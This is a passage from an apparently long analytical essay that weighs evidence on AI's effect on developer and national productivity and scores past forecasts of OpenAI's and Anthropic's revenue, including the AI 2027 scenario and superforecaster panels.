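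METR thinks the real gains were larger than the trial measured, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't help with the rest, saving her 20% of her time. If she withholds those four tasks for fear of having to do them by hand, the trial will show no effect.

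METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup has grown and is redesigning the study.

Surveys avoid the selection problem but rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but the chart may add little to the project.

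Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about this error, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

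### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The paper analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and uses colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to remove company-wide trends.

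Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, which is less than the full increase because some of it affected everybody. Two stricter methods gave only 14% and 18%, and the second result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

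The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. The typical pull request got longer, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. But the company had unusually good conditions for AI, with no limit on what staff could spend on it. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, and most large companies depend heavily on old code.

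Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of that money replaced spending on Cursor, which the company dropped in February, but AI revenue from this customer still grew many times faster than the customer's output.

The spending could still be worthwhile. If a programmer costs $12,500 a month, an extra $856 raises that by 7%. A 46% increase in output would easily justify it if the extra pull requests were as useful as the earlier ones, but He et al. could not measure how useful the extra pull requests were.

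Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains at stages of development closer to the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Matching across years avoids comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately. The next table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

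| What they counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A programmer with these tools writes 17 times as much code but releases only 30% more software. Some of the extra code is probably wordier, so the 17-fold figure overstates the initial gain. The drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is harder to dismiss.

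Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps has risen on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025, with little change on a fourth site, SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps have almost no users.

These data leave out software that companies write for themselves, such as an insurer's claims system, because it never appears in an app store. AI could be most useful there. Demirer and colleagues also can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people just haven't found them yet.

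### Firms

In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from producing the same amount with fewer people.

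US finance chiefs report larger gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 executives, found the largest effects in finance and high-skill services. According to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*, AI raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, and executives expected 3.0% in 2026. The two surveys needn't conflict, since the average would also be 1.8% if a tenth of firms gained 18% and the rest gained nothing. But these figures are executives' estimates, and few firms have a comparable department without AI to check them against.

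Administrative records are more reliable, though they usually cover jobs and pay rather than output. The best come from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of AI use to government data on every employee. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in 2025 and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, with no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Their *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) continues this work on the Danish labor market, and research at Denmark's central bank shows how particular firms can change while totals stay stable.

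*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) tracked firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms, relative to its earlier path, was 11% lower than at non-adopters. All of the difference came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but didn't lay off more. Such firms employ too few people to affect the national total.

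If those small firms sold as much as they would have otherwise, their output per worker rose by about 12%, a much larger gain than executives report. If their sales also fell 11% behind, productivity didn't change. We can't tell which happened from employment data alone. Wages didn't change in response, so they give no sign of higher productivity, but employers often keep such gains as profit.

### The national figures

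US output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In that quarter alone, it grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Together, these figures imply growth of only about 1.6% a year over the previous three quarters. Quarterly productivity growth is so erratic that one good quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

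*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares productivity growth of 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 with 2.4% a year since 2022. Optimists attribute the faster growth to new technology, but CSIS doubts that the pattern across industries fits that explanation. The timing doesn't fit generative AI well either. Spending on AI rose enormously in the past year, yet productivity grew slightly less than its average since 2022.

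Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

Building data centers can raise GDP even if nobody uses the AI that runs in them. Spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy and estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only 0.3%. When a company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, and GDP doesn't change because statisticians subtract imports. Furman assumes that imports supply three-quarters of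 the extra investment.

The stock market boom that accompanied the buildout has made households richer and more willing to spend. Together, the buildout and the boom have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Some of the extra output therefore comes from more people working, which doesn't raise output per hour.

None of this measures how much AI benefits the people who use it, and Furman leaves those gains out of his estimate. He believes they have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

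We can also use the national figures to test the multipliers that forecasters apply to AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from about $18 billion in August 2025 to $105 billion in August 2026. If half of the $87 billion increase came from the United States, where GDP is about $34 trillion, different multipliers imply these contributions to the year's 2.1% growth in productivity:

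| GDP added per dollar of AI revenue | AI's contribution | Left for everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | 0.4 points | 1.7% |
| $6 | 0.8 points | 1.3% |
| $10 | 1.3 points | 0.8% |

With a multiplier of three, AI could have contributed as much as its supporters would expect without being identifiable in the national figures. A multiplier of ten would mean that productivity otherwise grew by only 0.8%, well below the 2013–2019 average. That is possible, but it would be a strange coincidence for the rest of the economy to slow down just as AI took off. The calculation also omits other AI companies, whose revenue would raise AI's contribution in every row. The result therefore counts against Greenblatt's multiplier of ten, unless the benefits arrive well after the spending.

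### Gains that arrive late

The benefits of a new technology often arrive late because firms have to reorganize before they can use it well. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) gave the example of electric power. Factory owners had arranged their machines around one large engine that drove them all through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the building.

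Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that productivity statistics exaggerate such delays. Suppose an insurer with 100 employees sells $20 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its claims process around AI, and sales fall to $18 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics count the ten employees' hours but not the value of the process they are building. The next year all 100 do ordinary work, and sales reach $23 million. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although it is only 15% higher than before the redesign.

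Brynjolfsson and his coauthors call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would have raised measured US productivity at the end of 2017 by about 16%.

The study of the software company partly supports this explanation. Its developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months of AI use and twice as many after nine. They gained more in newer projects. But nine months is far shorter than the decades electrification took. If other firms learn as quickly, the heavy spending of early 2026 should affect national productivity by 2027.

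Hidden investment seems less likely to explain the national figures. To conceal a 1% gain in US output, firms would have to put about $340 billion a year of unrecorded work into AI projects, more than twice the worldwide revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That isn't impossible, since retraining staff and redesigning their work can cost much more than the software. But most firms that use AI use it in only a few departments, which doesn't look like reorganization on that scale.

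The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because almost any disappointing result could be the bottom of the curve. Anyone who relies on it should say when the gains ought to appear. If the J-curve explanation is right, productivity should rise first in the firms that reorganized first, which a forecaster could check.

### Bottlenecks

AI can speed up one step of a job without speeding up the next. At the company that tried to double its output, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

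Demirer and colleagues estimate how much such bottlenecks matter with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If code and human work are equally important, which is an assumption for this example, the standard formula is:

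output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code, human work and output all start at 1. If AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. But if human capacity doubled while code stayed at 2.8, output would reach 2.3. Once AI has increased the amount of code this much, nearly all further gains must come from speeding up the steps around coding.

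Firms are already trying to do this. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer pull requests. The company relieved the bottleneck without an obvious rise in errors, as measured by how often changes were undone, though this crude measure can miss security flaws and hard-to-maintain code.

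Other developers are also adopting AI for code review, but more cautiously. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers studied used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their reviews, but only 13–23% let AI write review comments without a person checking them. Trust in AI reviewers could grow quickly if their error rates stay low.

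Bottlenecks fit the evidence from software better than the other explanations do, because Demirer and colleagues observe the gains shrinking from one step to the next. But faster review won't help if customers don't want the extra software. Someone who already has a good weather app has little use for ten new ones. In that case, programmers would have to move to work that people value more, and the economy can take years to make that change.

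### Value missing from the statistics

The official figures miss some of AI's value. If statisticians counted the $183 billion a year in consumer surplus from AI, measured US output would be about 0.5% higher. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that would add only around 0.15 percentage points to annual growth.

Improvements in quality are harder to count. If a lawyer uses AI to find a mistake she would have missed, and charges the same fee, her client is better off but her measured output hasn't changed. This problem is much older than AI, so it can explain the lack of acceleration in measured productivity only if it has recently become worse.

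The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* describes how two of the bureau's economists, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, tried to measure AI's effects with current national statistics. They have to infer these effects by comparing industries. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the result weakens under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

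Poor GDP statistics can't explain all of the gap, because it also appears in data that don't depend on GDP. Demirer and colleagues counted software releases and downloads, and found much smaller gains in these than in coding. The executives who reported no effect on productivity were judging their own firms.

### Small gains

The simplest explanation is that AI hasn't yet made much difference to most work. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise US productivity by less than 1% over ten years. He was estimating total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its labor and equipment combined. His method needs only one multiplication:

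productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks. He assumed that using it would be worth the cost for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut the labor needed for a task by an average of 27%. Since labor makes up a little over half of a task's cost, the saving was about 14.4% of that cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

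Both inputs are now old. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which often required firms to pay for a custom system. A firm can now give a general-purpose model a new task for a few dollars, so AI should be worth using for a larger share of the tasks it can do. But the St. Louis Fed's data on job tasks show that use is still limited.

The newer studies also give different labor savings. If a developer releases 30% more software in the same time, each release takes 23% less labor. The 46% increase in He et al. implies a 32% saving, and METR's highest survey median, a doubling of value, implies 50%. The next table converts these to total cost savings using Acemoglu's method.

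| Source of the cost saving | 4.6% of tasks | 10% of tasks | 20% of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases (12%) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Acemoglu (14%) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| He and colleagues, pull requests (17%) | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| METR, highest survey median (27%) | 1.2% | 2.7% | 5.4% |

Acemoglu's assumption about how much AI reduces labor costs has held up surprisingly well. Measured by the software programmers release, AI saves slightly less labor than he assumed, even though programming is where it helps most. His assumption about the share of tasks AI affects now matters more, since raising it from 4.6% to 20% quadruples his estimate of AI's productivity gain.

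Even the highest figure in the table is only about half a percentage point of growth a year if the gain takes ten years. For AI to account for the whole improvement in US productivity growth since 2022, it would already have had to add more than 4%. That supports Carollo and colleagues' view that most of the improvement has other causes. (The comparison is loose because output per hour can also rise when firms buy more equipment.)

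But the method can't rule out a much larger effect from better AI, because its inputs describe AI like today's. By Erdil's figures, pay for jobs that people can do from home equals about 28% of US GDP. If AI did all of that work for a tenth of the cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25%. That figure is rough, because the formula works best for small changes and the displaced workers would have to find other productive work. Still, it shows that Acemoglu's low estimate comes from his assumptions about how much AI will be able to do, which people with short timelines dispute.

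### What the gap means for timelines

The gap is strong evidence against the claim that AI is already transforming the economy. US productivity growth of 2.1% is good but ordinary. In Greenblatt's scenario, where AI makes up a fifth of US GDP, the economy would grow by around 10% in the final year.

The gap counts much less against forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Frontier AI companies employ so few people that even enormous productivity gains there would barely affect national figures. Suppose they employed 50,000 people in the United States, each producing five times as much value as the average worker. If AI doubled their output, national productivity would rise by only about 0.2%, less than it often changes from one quarter to the next.

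AI companies also have fewer obstacles than most firms. Their code is mostly new, their staff are expert users, and they can use models they haven't released. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts for the Automated Coder mainly on coding speedups inside these companies, so weak productivity growth at insurers and hotels is little reason to change those forecasts.

The evidence on bottlenecks is more of a problem for such forecasts. AI research has slow steps too, such as waiting for scarce chips to run experiments and deciding which results to believe. If a lab's programmers write code three times as fast, its research might speed up by far less. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts automated coding separately, but readers can easily mistake that date for the date of automated research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that a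 good part of the gain from faster coding does speed up research at that lab.

Bottlenecks could also delay transformative AI until several years after AGI. Even if AI could do nearly all cognitive work, drug companies would still have to run clinical trials, and builders would still have to pour concrete. But AI that could do nearly everything would remove many of today's bottlenecks, including human code review. The small gains of 2026 are therefore better evidence of how quickly firms can use AI that still needs supervision than of what would happen if it didn't.

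If AI revenue keeps growing, its effect on productivity should soon be large enough to see. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue starts at $105 billion and triples each year, half of it comes from the United States, and each dollar adds three dollars to GDP. AI would then add about 0.9 percentage points to US growth in the year to the third quarter of 2027, and 2.8 points in the year after that. If revenue tripled twice and productivity growth stayed near 2%, we would have to conclude that customers were getting far less from AI than we assumed, or that the benefits take years to arrive.

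## How forecasts of AI revenue have fared

Outside forecasters mostly underestimated AI revenue, at least up to the summer of 2026. OpenAI has also beaten its own projections for yearly revenue, but it is about to fall far short of the run-rate target it set in October.

A fair score compares forecasts and results on the same measure of revenue, because run rate and booked revenue are easily confused. In late 2025 a podcast host asked Sam Altman how OpenAI could afford $1.4 trillion in commitments when it reportedly earned $13 billion a year. He answered, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). That appears wrong for booked revenue, since OpenAI's audited total for 2025 was $13.07 billion. He was probably right if he meant the run rate, which had already reached $13 billion in August and passed $20 billion by the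 end of the year.

### The scores

Most of OpenAI's projections became public through leaks from investor documents. Isaac and Griffith (2024) reported the first of these in *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*. The projections from early 2025 appear in Quartz and in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*. The outsiders' forecasts come mainly from Todd's review and from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario. Rolfes (2026), writing for the data company PitchBook, estimated Anthropic's revenue in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*.

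In the last column, a number above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | $11.6B revenue in 2025 | $13.1B | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $12.7B revenue in 2025 | $13.1B | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2024 | $25.6B revenue in 2026 | On course for $35B | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | Early 2025 | $29B revenue in 2026 | On course for $35B | 1.2 |
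| OpenAI | February 2026 | $30B revenue in 2026 | On course for $35B | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $70B run rate at the end of 2026 | $50B at the end of November | 0.7 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | $50B run rate at the end of June 2026 | About $56B | 1.1 |
| Rolfes | June 2026 | $35–44B revenue for Anthropic in 2026 | On course for $53–56B | 1.2–1.6 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $18B run rate for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20B | 1.1 |
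| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $38B run rate for the leading company in September 2026 | $65–71B | 1.7–1.9 |
| AI 2025 survey | Not stated | Combined revenue of the leading developers in 2025 | About twice the forecast | 2 |
| Superforecasters | Not stated | $90B run rate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $131B so far | 1.5 |
| Todd | Not stated | $225B run rate for frontier companies at the end of 2026 | $131B so far | 0.6 |

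Some of the outcomes are estimates. OpenAI's $35 billion assumes that its run rate stays at $50 billion through December. The low end of Anthropic's range assumes that its monthly sales stay at October's level, and the high end assumes that they keep growing at October's pace. Anthropic's run rate for the end of June is the geometric mean of its annualized revenue for the second and third quarters.

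### OpenAI's projections

OpenAI raised its long-term revenue forecasts much more than its near-term ones. Its projection for 2026 rose only from $25.6 billion to $30 billion in about a year and a half. Its projection for 2030 rose from $174 billion in early 2025 to about $200 billion that November (Fortune, 2025). Three months later, it was more than $280 billion (Ghaffary, 2026).

OpenAI should beat all its projections for 2026 despite a poor start to the year. By April it had missed several monthly sales targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

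In October, OpenAI told investors that its run rate would reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of the year, as Dina reports. At the end of November it was about $50 billion, roughly 20% below plan, which implies a plan of around $62 billion for that date. The run rate would have to grow 40% in December to reach $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026) notes that the final result isn't known, but a miss now looks almost certain.

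The target looked plausible when OpenAI set it. The run rate had risen by about $21 billion, or about 70%, in the third quarter, and OpenAI needed another $20 billion, or 40%, in the fourth. OpenAI had therefore allowed for a considerable slowdown in percentage growth, but the run rate stopped growing altogether.

A company's forecast of total revenue can also be accurate even when its forecasts for individual products are wrong. OpenAI forecast $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, according to The Information. Ads will bring in only about $1 billion this year if their run rate rose steadily between the figures reported since August. Other products more than made up for the shortfall, including the programming tool Codex, which lifted revenue in the first quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* (2026).

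Advertising matters more to the later forecasts. OpenAI expects it to bring in $11 billion in 2027 and $102 billion in 2030, over a third of the $284 billion it forecasts for that year. If OpenAI met the 2030 forecast, the advertising revenue would be weak evidence about AGI, because it would show that OpenAI had become a large advertising company like Google or Meta.

OpenAI projected in February that its 2027 revenue would be around $62 billion, according to The Decoder, or 1.8 times its likely revenue for 2026. EconoTimes also links to a projection of $105 billion by 2027. To reach that, OpenAI would have to triple its likely 2026 revenue if the figure is for the full year, or double its current run rate if the figure is a run rate. In 2025, when the podcast host guessed that OpenAI might reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?"

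### *AI 2027* and its grades

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the race to build AGI. The scenario's forecasters based OpenBrain's revenue path on two years of OpenAI's revenue, about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, and expected that growth to slow gradually. One reader objected that a straight line can be drawn through any two points. The forecasting company FutureSearch separately worked out how OpenBrain might reach a revenue run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027, given the advances in the scenario.

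The trend has held up well. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5-fold in 2025 and should grow about 2.7-fold in 2026. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI and grew much faster, so the leading company's run rate in September was almost twice what the scenario predicted. Even OpenAI exceeded the scenario's $38 billion.

Progress on most other measures was slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by dividing the pace of real progress by the predicted pace, so a change predicted to take six months that took twelve would score 0.5. Their overall grade in February 2026 was about 0.65 when averaged over categories and 0.75 when averaged over individual predictions. They raised the overall grade to about 0.75 in July after more data came in, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 0.7–0.9 in August.

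Benchmark scores and company valuations were two of the slower measures. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario also had AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that until October. The estimated speedup of AI research from using AI was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

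*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 90%, they would begin in the spring of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true dates would be somewhat later than this calculation gave in February, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

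Todd points out that the scenario described what the forecasters thought was the single most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later. A pace below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were overconfident.

### Superforecasters and other panels

Todd reviewed forecasts by superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting world events, mostly in geopolitics. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed that level by July.

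The superforecasters expected AI revenue to keep growing quickly. The combined run rate was $30 billion at the start of 2026, so their forecast of $90 billion required it to triple during the year, about as fast as it had grown in 2024. The forecast was too low because growth sped up, which hardly anyone expected. The acceleration also astonished You and Bye, who follow these companies' revenue for a living.

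The survey of AI forecasts for 2025 was further off. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the leading developers' combined revenue was about twice what respondents predicted.

Todd overestimated revenue, although he underestimated AI on several other measures, as other forecasters generally did. His median forecast for frontier revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he already suspected in October was too high. The total is now about $131 billion and would have to rise by more than 70% before January to reach his median. He says the result should still fall within his confidence interval.

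### Analysts and investors

Analysts' long-range forecasts for Anthropic already look cautious. By May 2026, an analyst at the bank HSBC had predicted revenue of $241 billion in 2030, and the investment firm Coatue had predicted $200 billion in 2031. A leaked document put Anthropic's own projection at around $150 billion for 2029. If Anthropic's revenue is about $55 billion in 2026, it will need to grow 45% a year to match HSBC's forecast, 30% a year to match Coatue's and 40% a year to match its own, all less than the 47% it grew in the third quarter alone.

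The leaked projection is probably out of date. Anthropic has since ordered so much computing power that it would need annual revenue of about $230 billion around mid-2029 to keep earning $2 for each dollar it spends on compute.

Even short-range estimates went wrong. In June, Rolfes expected Anthropic to book $35–44 billion in revenue in 2026. It had booked $33 billion by the end of September and probably passed the top of his range in November. His conservative estimate was that existing customers were paying 1.4 times as much as a year earlier, and his upper limit was 1.7 times. According to the prospectus, they were paying about nine times as much.

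The price of Anthropic's shares gives another forecast, because investors would pay so much only if they expected large profits. Rolfes worked backward from the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in the middle of 2026:

1. He assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year, and that after 2030 Anthropic's free cash flow, the cash left after all its spending, will grow 3% a year. A company like that is worth 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or about 11 times, its next year's free cash flow.
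2. To give investors their 12%, the company's value has to rise to roughly $1.4–1.5 trillion by the end of 2029. Dividing by 11 gives free cash flow of $120–135 billion in 2030.
3. If 30–35% of revenue ends up as free cash flow, revenue in 2030 has to be $345–450 billion.

That is growth of 62–73% a year for four years, starting from a run rate of $50 billion. He called such growth unprecedented for a company of this size.

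Anthropic's valuation has more than doubled since then. Landymore gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the IPO, and Forlini reports that the shares were trading 45% above their IPO price in early December, so the company is now worth about $2.2 trillion. The same steps give revenue of roughly $790–920 billion in 2030, which would require revenue to double every year for four years.

This result depends heavily on the first assumption. A company that had doubled its revenue every year until 2030 wouldn't slow to 3% growth in 2031. If its free cash flow instead grew 25% a year for five more years before slowing to 3%, today's price would require revenue of only $350–410 billion in 2030, or growth of around 60% a year.

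A share price is also an average over good and bad outcomes. Investors who gave Anthropic a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth $1.3 trillion would value it at about $2.2 trillion. Most investors could therefore expect fairly ordinary growth even if a small chance of something like AGI accounted for nearly half of the price.

Investors don't expect Anthropic to keep growing as fast as it has. In the debate over Schubert's essay, one skeptic calculated what the company would be worth today if its revenue rose 300-fold again, to $9 trillion in 2029. Even if investors valued it at only one year's revenue and required a return of 25% a year, it would be worth $4.6 trillion, more than twice its current price.

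### What the skeptics predicted

Skeptics of AI companies have made few revenue forecasts that anyone can score. Most of their claims are about profit, and many of those are still unresolved.

David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital published the best-known example, *AI's $600B Question*, in June 2024. He started with Nvidia's expected sales of AI chips, about $150 billion a year. He doubled this to cover the other costs of a data center, and again so that the companies selling the computing power could make a 50% margin. The resulting $600 billion was the revenue AI would need to bring in to justify a year's investment, not a prediction that AI revenue would stay small.

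Revenue has grown a lot since then, but so has investment. The generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, a third of Cahn's figure. Spending on data centers and their equipment in the United States is about $840 billion a year, and doubling that to allow for the same margin puts the revenue needed at nearly $1.7 trillion. A data center can earn money for several years, so this revenue needn't all arrive at once, but Cahn's question is as open as it was in 2024.

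Ed Zitron was wrong to doubt Anthropic's $30 billion run rate, but his broader argument that AI companies can't cover their costs has not been refuted. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, although Anthropic's small operating profit in the second quarter counts against his argument.

The Information reports that the investor Jim Chanos suggested in February that OpenAI's projections were maybe "just guesses". He gave no figure of his own, and the projections could still prove accurate even if they were guesses.

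According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made in 2026, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, called the idea "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about what AI could do, but that doesn't show whether he would have predicted AI revenue badly.

### Tests still running

Several forecasts will be easy to score over the next few years. The table shows the growth each would need, starting from either Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October or the two companies' expected revenue for 2026.

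| Forecast or test | Date | Growth needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's run rate reaches $100B, as in Larsen's extrapolation | End of 2026 | 11% a month |
| Anthropic's run rate reaches $125B | End of 2026 | 24% a month |
| Anthropic's run rate reaches $200B | June 1, 2027 | 14% a month |
| The leading company's run rate reaches $100B, as FutureSearch estimated for OpenBrain | Mid-2027 | 3% a month |
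| OpenAI earns $62B | 2027 | 77% in a year |
| Anthropic earns $150B | 2029 | 40% a year |
| Anthropic earns $241B | 2030 | 45% a year |
| OpenAI earns $280B | 2030 | 68% a year |
| Anthropic earns $200B | 2031 | 30% a year |

The second and third rows come from the debate over Schubert's essay. In the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion, a skeptic calculated that it would reach $200 billion in less than a year if it kept growing as it had since 2023. The skeptic offered to bet $20, payable to the winner's chosen charity, that the run rate wouldn't reach $200 billion by June 1, 2027, and was also willing to bet that it wouldn't reach $125 billion by the end of 2026.

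The skeptic would very probably win the December bet, because Anthropic would need to grow much faster than it did in October. For the skeptic to lose the June bet, Anthropic would have to grow about 14% a month for seven months in a row, as it did in October, its best recent month. That seems unlikely but possible, since the company grew more than twice as fast in the spring.

It is unclear whether Anthropic will reach the $100 billion that Larsen forecast, but its end-of-year results should settle the question. If it falls just short, at $95 billion for example, its revenue will still have grown about tenfold in a year, so it would be unreasonable to treat the result as a refutation.

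FutureSearch's estimate, which might have seemed wild in 2025, now requires less growth than almost any other forecast in the table.

### Which forecasts people remember

Lists of past forecasts can give opposite impressions, depending on who chose the forecasts. Todd concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records the most prominent public predictions, suggests that forecasters overestimated it. By September, the site had settled five of its eleven predictions. One had come true, and the other four were too optimistic, including Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

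The two lists don't contradict each other. A bold claim by a chief executive attracts attention because it goes beyond what most people expect, so a list of loud predictions will contain many that were too optimistic. Todd relied mostly on panels, whose members give a number for each question whether or not anybody finds it interesting. For judging how well informed people predict revenue, the panels are the better evidence. (None of the five settled predictions was about revenue anyway.)

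We also tend to check the forecasts of companies that succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic are famous because their sales grew so fast. Other AI start-ups must have shown investors ambitious projections too, but few people revisit those after a company fails. Including them would surely make company forecasts look much worse. Few people revisit the forecasts of skeptics who correctly doubted those start-ups, either.

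Even the agreement among outsiders is weaker evidence than it looks. The superforecasters and *AI 2027* both underestimated 2026 revenue mostly because sales of coding agents surged early in the year, so their errors are closer to one mistake than two. Rolfes made a separate mistake, since he wrote in June and already knew about the surge. The record is therefore only a weak reason to expect that today's forecasts for 2027 are also too low, and OpenAI's experience in the autumn shows that the direction of the error can change quickly.

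### Revenue forecasts and AGI forecasts

If people who predicted revenue well also predicted AI progress well, we could use the revenue record to decide whose AGI timeline to trust. So far the two kinds of accuracy don't go together reliably:

- The superforecasters were too low on revenue and too low on benchmarks.
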